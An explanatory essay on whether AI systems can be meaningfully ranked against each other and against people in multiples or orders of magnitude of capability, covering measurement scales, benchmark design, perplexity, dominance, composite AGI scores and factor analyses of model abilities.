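# Can AI systems be ranked against humans, and against each other, in orders of magnitude of capability?

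## What it would take for "ten times as capable" to mean something

The capability of an AI system is what the system can do, as distinct from its score on any one test. Developers, investors and governments often compare AI systems by capability, with one another and with people. Most of the tests they use are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Because a benchmark yields a number, people often express these comparisons as multiples. They say that one model is twice as good as another, ten times smarter than a person, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the best human expert. Whether such a claim is true, false or meaningless depends on what somebody measured and the kind of scale they used.

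The largest multiple in wide circulation comes from Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In June 2024 he told shareholders that artificial superintelligence would exceed human capabilities by a factor of 10,000 (Reuters, *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions*, 2024). He expected artificial general intelligence within three to five years and said it would be just ten times smarter than humans (Robson, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, 2024). At the 2026 shareholder meeting he still defined superintelligence by the factor of 10,000 (The Standard, *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBank's Son*). In his written message for SoftBank's 2026 report, he gave no factor and predicted only that AI "will far surpass human intelligence" (Son, *CEO Message*, 2026).

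In February 2025 Elon Musk made the same kind of claim about two AI systems, presenting Grok 3, a chatbot from his company xAI, as "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2" (Axios, *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot*, 2025). In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They gave no multiple, but such a limit still requires some way of telling how far ahead of people a machine is.

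These statements answer different questions. Take three systems, A, B and C, with A the strongest and C the weakest.

- Order: is A above B?
- Distance: is the gap from A to B larger than the gap from B to C?
- Ratio: is A ten times B?

In his written message, Son makes a claim about order, with some emphasis. His figure of 10,000 and Musk's "order of magnitude" are claims about ratio. Evidence that settles the order can leave the distance and the ratio completely open, so a speaker can be right that one system beats another and still have no grounds for the number.

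### Orders of magnitude and logarithms

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number. The logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 10,000 is 4, and that of 2 is about 0.30. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, so the number of orders of magnitude between two quantities *x* and *y* is

log₁₀(*x*/*y*) = log₁₀ *x* − log₁₀ *y*.

On Son's figures, if a person counts as 1, general intelligence counts as 10 and superintelligence as 10,000. The step from a person to general intelligence is one order of magnitude, or 9 units. The step from general intelligence to superintelligence is three orders of magnitude, or 9,990 units. The second step is therefore three times as large as the first in orders of magnitude, but 1,110 times as large in units.

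Each order of magnitude is a multiplication by ten, so calling one system "three orders of magnitude ahead" of another means calling it a thousand times as capable. This assumes that ratios of capability exist, even though counting steps makes the claim sound like one about distance.

### What each kind of scale allows

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens published "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement", which sorts scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing or inventing information. His simplest type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. In the other three types, the numbers represent a quantity of some sort.

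| Scale | Rescaling that does no harm | Example | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving transformation, however much it stretches or shrinks the gaps | Finishing places in a race | A is above B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | Also: the gap A to B is larger than, or twice, the gap B to C |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Kelvins, metres | Also: A is ten times B |

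A statement about measurements is meaningful if it stays true when we rescale the numbers in any way the scale permits. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The gap between the two higher temperatures is twice the gap between the two lower ones on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18), so that comparison is meaningful. Saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C is not, because the ratio in Fahrenheit is 1.36. Both scales put zero at an arbitrary point. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, and on it the two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the warmer one is 3.5 percent hotter.

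Son's 2017 prediction in Barcelona that within three decades a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the human average fails in the same way (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). Test designers set the average IQ at 100 by convention, which would give the computer an IQ of 100,000. If they had set the average at 0, nobody's intelligence would be any different, but 1,000 times the average would be 0 and the computer would be exactly average. The equal steps of the IQ scale also owe a good deal to convention. Designers of classical tests rank the test takers and then spread the ranks over a bell curve, which makes the distance from 85 to 100 the same as the distance from 130 to 145.

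### Three scores under four rescalings

Suppose A, B and C score 80, 40 and 20 out of 100 on a test. If we know only that a higher score means more ability, any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order describes the three systems equally well. Four such transformations follow.

| Scale | A | B | C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 80 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
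| Square of the score | 6,400 | 1,600 | 400 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 4 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| 100 − 1,000/score | 87.5 | 75 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 1.17 |

A leads B and B leads C in every row, but nothing else stays the same. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C on the raw scores, four times as large on the squares, equal on the logarithms, and smaller in the last row. The ratio of A to B ranges from 1.17 to 4. The difference in orders of magnitude also changes, with A 0.6 orders above C on the raw scores and 1.2 on the squares.

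Ordinary ways of reporting the same result also give different ratios, so the problem doesn't depend on squaring test scores. A gets twice as many answers right as B (80 against 40). B makes three times as many mistakes as A (60 against 20). A's odds of a right answer, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, are 4 to 1 against B's 2 to 3, which is six times as high. The same answers therefore make A two, three or six times as good as B, depending on the measure, and a press release could accurately use any of the three figures.

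### From a score to a capability

Besides sound numbers, a claim about capability requires two inferences. The first is from the score to what the test measures, since a system may do well because it is good at questions of that kind or because it was lucky. The second is from what the test measures to what people care about, such as from answering exam questions to being good at mathematics. This second inference depends heavily on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

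If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but hardly anyone would say she is 50 percent better. If a third pupil scores 3, the gap in marks between the first two is double the gap between the second and third, but hardly anyone would say the same of the gaps in ability.

Order gets through because it needs so little. Suppose that score and true ability together follow a bell-shaped distribution, with a correlation of *r*. Pick two test takers at random. The chance that the one with the higher score is also the abler is

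1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

With a correlation of 0.8, the higher scorer of two is the more capable about 80 percent of the time. Chaining two such correlations, with unrelated errors, lowers the correlation to 0.64, but the higher scorer is still the more capable about 72 percent of the time. Any positive correlation predicts better than a coin toss, and a wide difference in scores predicts much better than these averages, which include many near-ties.

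To compare distances between abilities, the relation between score and ability has to be a straight line or a curve whose shape is known. A strong correlation is not enough. Even a test that involves no luck and ranks everyone perfectly can stretch one part of the range and squeeze another, as the table above did. Repeating the test averages out luck but doesn't correct this distortion. Ratios require both a straight line and a true zero, but a score of zero usually means that the test had no items easy enough, and seldom that the ability is absent.

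Sometimes both inferences are sound. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, and allowing for wind or starting blocks would not change that. Time and distance have true zeros, and running speed is very nearly what "fast" means. Football is a more typical case. No one disputes that Zinedine Zidane was better than the average professional, who is better than the average child. Several of the things that make a good footballer, such as running speed, can be measured on ratio scales. But Zidane did not run ten times as fast as other professionals or kick the ball ten times as hard, and a player who doubled his speed would not become twice as good at football. By titles or career earnings, however, the best players are orders of magnitude above the rest. These are all real measurements, but they agree only on who is better, not on the size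 of the gap in footballing ability.

### Why most benchmark scores lack natural units

Most AI benchmarks are like the maths test, and some critics of AI progress charts attribute this to how the benchmarks are built. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and the score is the share completed, so whoever picks the tasks decides how much of the scale each range of ability takes up. Unlike a sprint time, which is measured over a physical distance, a percentage point isn't based on any natural unit.

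Suppose tasks come in 100 levels of difficulty, and A can do everything up to level 80, B up to level 40 and C up to level 20. A designer who writes one item for each level gets the earlier scores of 80, 40 and 20. Another designer, who is especially interested in levels 21 to 40, writes 10 items for levels 1 to 20, 60 for levels 21 to 40, 10 for levels 41 to 80 and 20 for levels 81 to 100. On her test, A scores 80, B scores 70 and C scores 10. Both tests are legitimate and give the same order, but the larger gap is between A and B on the first (40 points against 20) and between B and C on the second (60 against 10).

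Real benchmarks raise the same doubt. FrontierMath began as a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The new model might be much better at mathematics, or it might have picked up one technique that solves 60 fairly similar problems. The score would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires reading the problems, which means using the benchmark more as a collection of examples than as a measurement.

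Combining many benchmarks probably cancels out some of the distortions of each. But benchmark designers all want tests that separate the current leading models, so they concentrate their items in the same range of difficulty. Twenty benchmarks showing one trend may therefore amount to far fewer than twenty independent observations. Statistical indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combine benchmarks more carefully, but their units come from the statistical model.

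Some measures do have units. The length of task a system can finish is measured in minutes, an AI agent's profits are measured in dollars, and ratings based on wins and losses, such as Elo in chess, translate into odds of winning. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, also has a unit, and it helps clarify Musk's claim. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) put the training compute of Grok 3 at ten times that of Grok 2. This is a real order of magnitude, since compute has a true zero and a unit, but it measures what went into the model. To conclude that Grok 3 is ten times as capable, one would have to show that capability grows in proportion to compute.

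A more charitable reading of such claims is that nobody means them literally. When programmers speak of a "10x engineer", they usually mean someone who gets ten times as much done, or simply someone far better than the rest. The first meaning is a ratio of output, which one can try to measure. The second ranks the engineer well above the others, with "ten" used only for emphasis.

### Perplexity as a proposed yardstick

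Natural units do not rescue the second inference, as a current proposal shows. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity; he is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit real text:

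perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported.

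Perplexity is a very clean measure of prediction. Yet Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, and says he does not know what they will be. If the logarithm is the natural one, that range is about 1.97 to 2.01 in perplexity, a difference of 2 percent. If he is right, a very small improvement in prediction comes with a large change in what people care about, and we can infer little about the size of that change from the size of the improvement.

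Even ranking models by log-perplexity can mislead, because developers cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total of 100 for the sum of −ln *p*ᵢ. The model that cuts the passage into 125 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while the model that cuts it into 160 has 0.625 and wrongly appears better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects for this difference.

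With that repair, perplexity could serve for part of what OpenAI wants, a rule that no developer may pass a given threshold without proof of safeguards. That rule only requires ranking models, to tell which side of the threshold each is on. Limiting how much smarter than people a system may become would also require placing people on the same scale and having a meaningful measure of the distance between them and the system. Constantin noted that OpenAI did not specify in its post where the safeguards threshold should be.

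### Ordering the gaps

Even firm sceptics of capability scales concede that people can often judge more than order, because they can also roughly rank the gaps between positions. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, became incoherent within a few paragraphs, while GPT-4, from 2023, passed professional exams. Few who used both would doubt that the gap between them is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and its next minor update, and they need no unit to see it. The argument about footballers also relies on this kind of judgement, since anyone who says that running speed is a poor measure of footballing ability must already have some sense of that ability.

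Psychologists call a scale that ranks both the items and the gaps between them an ordered metric scale. It lies between an ordinal and an interval scale. If C is at 0 and A is at 1, and the gap from C to B is smaller than the gap from B to A, then B lies below one half. If another system, D, lies between B and A, and each gap from C up to A is larger than the one before, then B must lie below one third and D below two thirds, because the three gaps add up to 1. As more systems are added, an agreed ranking of all the gaps between them confines their positions to narrower and narrower ranges.

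The main weakness of this approach is that people may disagree about which gap is larger. Someone who uses AI for programming and someone who uses it for conversation may rank the same two gaps in opposite ways without either being wrong, because they have different capabilities in mind. Judgement also fails when both systems are better than the judge.

Ranking gaps in capability cannot establish a true zero, so it cannot justify saying that a system is ten times as capable as a person. But an interval scale, if someone can build one, would support a different "ten times" claim, because the ratio of two gaps doesn't depend on where zero is. One could say that a system is ten times as far above the average professional as the best professional is, which would be a testable claim about how far AI has passed people.

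## Whether AI systems and people can be put in one order: narrow and general ability

Ranking A above B requires a measure to compare them by. A single ability such as sprinting provides an obvious one, but most comparisons between AI systems and people cover many abilities at once. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any person but can do nothing else, so whether it is more capable than a person depends on how much weight arithmetic is given.

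Many discussions of AI progress assume what Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the linear model, which holds that every mind has a place, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, goes below people on this line even if it does its task better than any of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes at about the human level, and superintelligence, which exceeds people in practically every domain, goes far above it. Claims of exponential growth in intelligence also assume the line, because a growth curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model altogether. If they are right, a claim like Son's is doubtful whether or not his factor of 10,000 is plausible, because it assumes that intelligence can be measured on one line.

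### The case against a single line

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others. No way of sorting them, or of deciding how much each counts, is the uniquely correct one.
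3. Nobody can turn performance across all of them into one number without sorting and weighting them.
4. So any single number for general intelligence is arbitrary.

They imagine someone who sorts tasks into types, weights the types and calculates an intelligence of 3.56 according to "Model X". Somebody else could always build an about equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different result. Taking people as the standard wouldn't help, because they also succeed in only a small part of all possible environments. We can't get much done at the bottom of the sea, detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and a dolphin could set a test of general intelligence that all of us would fail.

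Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's "The Global Brain Argument", which describes "savant" systems that far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short of them at others. Her examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT. To match a normal person at every task, such a chatbot would have to get better at some and worse at others. AI could therefore go from savant to superintelligence without resembling a person in between, and Schneider warns that anyone who expects a humanlike AI to come first may be surprised.

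That warning holds even if there is a line. A system whose overall score rises smoothly from below the human score to above it must equal it at some moment, though it may look nothing like a person at the time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that there is a well-defined overall level of ability. In practice, each composite score would then give its own date for the arrival of human-level AI, and the dates could be years apart.

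Few people dispute that AI ability is uneven. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes their abilities as "jagged" relative to those of people in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures a system by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so the same AI might manage a job of several days in one trade and fail at one of a few minutes in another.

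The argument's definition of intelligence is its least controversial part, since standard AI textbooks use similar ones. Someone who cares only about office work might object that grasping objects or finding a way through a forest doesn't belong on the list. Removing them still leaves open how much weight law should have relative to programming.

The premise that the weights are arbitrary is harder to assess, because "arbitrary" can mean that there are several defensible choices or that there is no reason for any of them. Statisticians who calculate inflation weight prices by what households spend. No basket of goods is uniquely correct, and a pensioner and a student face different rates of inflation, but weighting by spending is plainly better than weighting at random. An employer could likewise weight abilities by the hours that staff spend using them. The reason for those weights would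 come from the employer's purpose, so the resulting number would measure usefulness to that employer. The premise looks right as a claim about general intelligence considered apart from any purpose.

 

Without a purpose, there is no reason to prefer one set of weights, so no single number is the correct measure of general intelligence. It may still be possible to rank AI systems and people. If abilities rise and fall together, nearly all weightings will produce the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they write that a linear scale loses information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. And if one system is better at everything, it will rank higher under any weighting. Whether abilities are correlated strongly enough, or one system is better at everything, is an empirical question.

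### A chess engine, a language model and a person

A small example shows how much can depend on the weights. Suppose we score three abilities from 0 to 100, with invented numbers.

| | Chess | Writing | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Person | 20 | 50 | 65 |

Here are five ways of turning each row into one number.

| Rule | Engine | Model | Person | Ranking |
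|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 33 | 50 | 45 | Model, person, engine |
| Mean, chess 60%, the others 20% each | 60 | 50 | 35 | Engine, model, person |
| Mean, housework 60%, the others 20% each | 20 | 34 | 53 | Person, model, engine |
| Maximum (best ability) | 100 | 90 | 65 | Engine, model, person |
| Minimum (worst ability) | 0 | 10 | 20 | Person, model, engine |

Each of the three comes first under some rule, and moving the 60 percent from chess to housework reverses the ranking. Which rule makes sense depends on the use. The maximum suits someone who can choose the best of many programs for each job, while the minimum matters when a system must work unsupervised on a job that any single weakness could ruin. The mean suits a mix of jobs in which a gain on one makes up for a loss on another.

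All five rules also assume that a score of 50 in chess is worth as much as a score of 50 in writing. If the scores are only ordinal, we can replace the chess scores of 100, 50 and 20 with 100, 10 and 5, which keeps their order. With equal weights, the language model then averages 37 and the person 40, so the person overtakes the model even though neither's abilities have changed.

### Dominance

One system dominates another on a list of tasks if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. Write *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* for the scores of A and B on task *i*, and *wᵢ* for the weight of that task, which cannot be negative. If A dominates B, then

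Σ *wᵢaᵢ* − Σ *wᵢbᵢ* = Σ *wᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) ≥ 0,

because no term in the last sum is negative. No choice of weights can put B ahead, and neither can the maximum or the minimum. Dominance also requires nothing more than an order within each task, so it survives any order-preserving transformation, even a different one for every task.

Conversely, if each of two systems is better at something, we can rank either one first by giving nearly all the weight to a task it does better. Dominance therefore gives exactly the rankings on which all weightings agree. This is called a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unranked. In the example above, it leaves every pair unranked. A language model that scored 60, 95 and 70 would dominate the person, but not the chess engine.

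People often overlook that an AI system could have uneven abilities and still be better than humans at all of them. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, complained that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write Python and dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 had just managed the same task. Another asked how long it would be before AI was vastly better than human experts at one thing and "merely far above them" at another. Such an AI would still be uneven, but it would rank above the experts however the two abilities were weighted.

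Strict dominance is a demanding standard, though, because a single exception rules it out. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages over AI systems as long as human minds and AI systems have different architectures. They also point out that one bizarre error doesn't show that a system is less capable overall. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and no one concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

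Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss exceptions in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* If a man composes better music than his sister and she writes better novels, there is no obvious way to tell which of them is smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, it is a little silly to insist that they are equally smart. If each skill is given a weight and all the margins are equal, he comes out ahead only if his one skill carries more than half of the total weight.

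This reply is good but limited. A single skill sometimes does deserve that much weight, because the others are of little use without it. The figure of two thousand also depends on how one divides up skills. A chess engine beats people in thousands of different openings, but hardly anyone would count those as thousands of skills. Near-dominance is convincing when the tasks are really different from one another.

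*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025) makes a similar point through a parody, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". The parody argues that no machine could be larger than a person, since height, weight and volume are different measures and nobody has agreed on one. This is absurd for a cargo ship, which exceeds a person on all three. But a four-metre tent pole is taller than a person and weighs less, so whether it is larger depends on the measure. The post then defines AGI as the point at which people can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than they are, and concedes that people may not meet the same standard when compared with chimpanzees.

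### Weights from mathematics

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed weights that don't depend on what people happen to care about. Their universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. In principle the formula gives one number for any agent, whether a person, a chess engine or a bacterium.

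Nobody can calculate that number exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program for a chess environment takes 10 bits and the shortest for a conversation takes 12. Chess then counts four times as much as conversation. On another machine, with a built-in command for conversation, chess might take 12 bits and conversation 5, so conversation would count 128 times as much as chess.

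For any two reference machines, a theorem limits the difference between the lengths to a constant number of bits, but this limit is too loose to solve the problem. A constant of 100 bits is trivial when compressing large files. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the length is an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about thirty orders of magnitude.

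In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" that for any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because if two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads to that situation and then rewards only what the first one did. Even ranking by dominance therefore requires someone to choose a list of tasks that excludes such contrived environments.

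### Levels and scores modelled on people

Other proposals explicitly use human ability as the standard. "Levels of AGI" (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Above a level for systems with no AI, the performance levels are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (at least the 90th), Virtuoso (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Each level has a narrow and a general version. The paper classified the chess engine Stockfish as a narrow system at the Superhuman level and the ChatGPT of the time as a general system at the Emerging level.

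The grid doesn't rank those two by capability, which is one of its merits. It is a partial order, in which one system is clearly above another only if its performance is at least as high and it is at least as general. But to earn a level in the general column, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, so someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how many are "most". The levels also don't measure how far apart systems are in capability, because percentiles are ranks.

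In March 2026, DeepMind published a successor framework that starts from a taxonomy of cognitive abilities and so produces a profile for each system. The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival method, discuss it in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*. They consider it better grounded than an earlier proposal of the same type, but object that it provides no general scales on which to place both tasks and systems. Their own method uses 18 such scales.

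In the earlier proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of research on human test results, and make each worth 10 points out of 100. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

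| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (AGI Score) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so it can be ranked above GPT-4 without weighting the abilities. The ratio between their scores, however, depends on the weights. GPT-5's total is 2.1 times GPT-4's, but the ratio falls to 1.6 (29 points against 18) if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are counted. If only reasoning, vision and hearing are counted, there is no ratio, because GPT-4 has no points. The claim that GPT-5 is more capable than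 GPT-4 is therefore much better supported than the claim that it is twice as capable.

The AGI Score also caps each row at 10 points, so a system that solved problems beyond every living mathematician would still get 10 for mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the AI systems of the time as narrower than well-educated people but "far smarter on some specific tasks", and the cap keeps the score from reflecting how much smarter. The score measures how much of a human profile a system covers, so it can't be used to show how far AI has gone beyond people.

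Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all abilities equally to give priority to breadth, and they grant that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system with a total score of 90 percent but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also say that a mind, like an engine, is limited by its weakest parts. Taken literally, this comparison implies that a system's overall score should be its lowest score on any ability, which is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

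Whether the mean or the minimum better summarizes a system's ability depends on how well its strengths can compensate for its weaknesses. Developers compensate for missing long-term memory by letting a model read a lot of text at once, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this workaround is expensive and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, the mean is a fair summary of ability on short tasks but misleading for long ones.

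### Whether abilities rise together

The choice of weights would matter less if systems that are good at one thing were usually good at others, as is true of people. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and he explained this by a general factor of intelligence. IQ tests rely on the same pattern.

There is now strong evidence that the abilities of AI models are related to one another. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Rank correlations don't depend on equal distances between scores. Some sceptics used to argue that AI had no general ability comparable to that of people, because its abilities arrived in an odd order. Computers mastered chess long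 before conversation, and language models wrote fluent essays while they still miscounted the letters in a word. This order shows that a human scale can mislead about AI, but the abilities of AI models can still be related to one another.

Researchers summarise such patterns by factor analysis or principal component analysis, two related methods that look for a few underlying dimensions behind many test results. The simplest case gives a feel for the numbers. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the best single composite captures a share of

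*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*

of the total variation in standardised scores. Four tests that correlate at 0.9 give 92.5 percent. Four unrelated tests give 25 percent, so a percentage means little without the number of tests.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models on 12 tests. All correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people, but it fitted the data poorly on its own, and they needed a second, smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They suggest that the general factor was so strong partly because the tests were very reliable and rather alike, with none testing spatial ability, for example. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*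 (2026) reports a single factor accounting for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and also treats this partly as a sign that the benchmarks measure the same thing.

Other analyses found more dimensions. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these explained 82 percent of the variation, though they acknowledge that the fit was poor with so few models. Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. If the tuning causes both differences, it may well be that neither a model nor its tuned version dominates the other.

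In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the first component captured about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. A second, only borderline significant, separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The models at the agent end all came from Anthropic's Claude family, hence the title. These results are only weak evidence about why models improve at everything, a question the post also raises. Models may share one underlying ability, or developers may pay for separate improvements in everything that customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Testing models on a task that no developer had trained them for could help distinguish the two explanations, since only a shared ability would be likely to help there.

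According to the ADeLe Team, these studies disagree because benchmark collections are too narrow and differ in what they leave out, and because the models keep changing. Factor analysis works from differences between models, so an ability that all the models in a sample have, or all lack, cannot appear as a factor. AI abilities lack the stable structure of human ones, and no one has spent decades putting together varied tests for them, as psychologists did for humans.

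In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component captured 90 percent of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. Some of this comes from progress, because later models are better at almost everything, much as older children have both larger feet and larger vocabularies. After Krakauer removed the time trend, 77 percent remained, so models that are good for their date on one benchmark tend to be good for their date on the others.

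He then split the models by release date and used four benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 92 percent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80 percent among the next seven. It was 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. This decline is consistent with growing specialisation, but Krakauer says that four models are far too few to establish it.

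He also reports that after he removed the general component from the five benchmarks, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because when all five tests contribute almost equally to the general component, removing it forces the remainders to add up to nearly zero, and their average correlation must then be close to −1/4. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. They were the two hardest tests of mathematics and science, and the tests of school arithmetic and programming.

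Even strong correlations between tests don't put every system in one order. If two randomly chosen systems are compared on ten unrelated tests, the chance that one beats the other on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the chance is 2 in 11, or 18 percent. At 0.7, which is near Epoch AI's figures, it is about 35 percent, so in most random pairs each system would still beat the other on at least one test. Systems several years apart, like GPT-4 and GPT-5, are much more likely to be in a clear order than two models from the same month.

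### One axis for models, another for people

All of these correlations are between AI models. Ranking models against people would require one axis that works for both, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a shared axis works badly. Human brains resemble one another, and so do language models, which is why each group has a useful axis of its own. He writes that the two axes correlate only poorly, but he gives no figure, so this is best read as an informed judgement. He expects that IQ tests would still distinguish better models from worse ones, and that AI benchmarks would still distinguish abler people from less able ones, but much less well than IQ tests work on people and benchmarks work on models.

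In the AGI Scores, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have zero for long-term memory storage. A factor analysis of models that all share this weakness won't detect it, because it doesn't distinguish any of them from the rest. Yet it is one of the largest differences between these models and people, who form new memories all day. The ADeLe Team call it inconsistent to say language models have only one to three underlying abilities and also to describe them as jagged. Their own point about shared abilities removes most of the inconsistency, since models can differ from one another mainly along one dimension and still differ from people along many.

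This is also why a high IQ score means less for a machine. Among people, performance on IQ test puzzles correlates with many abilities that the test leaves out. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that this is a fact about one species, and language models that score above the human average do not necessarily have the other abilities that usually accompany such a score. Lewis adds that nobody should treat human abilities as the natural standard from which AI departs. By a bat's standards, people have extraordinary vision and terrible sonar.

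### What a ranking has to declare

Some comparisons between AI and people avoid these problems because they don't require weighting the tasks. If a system matches or beats a group of people on every task in a stated list, it is ahead of them on that list, whatever the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares need only claims of this type, because they ask whether AI will surpass people at skills of immense practical importance, not what level of intelligence ChatGPT has.

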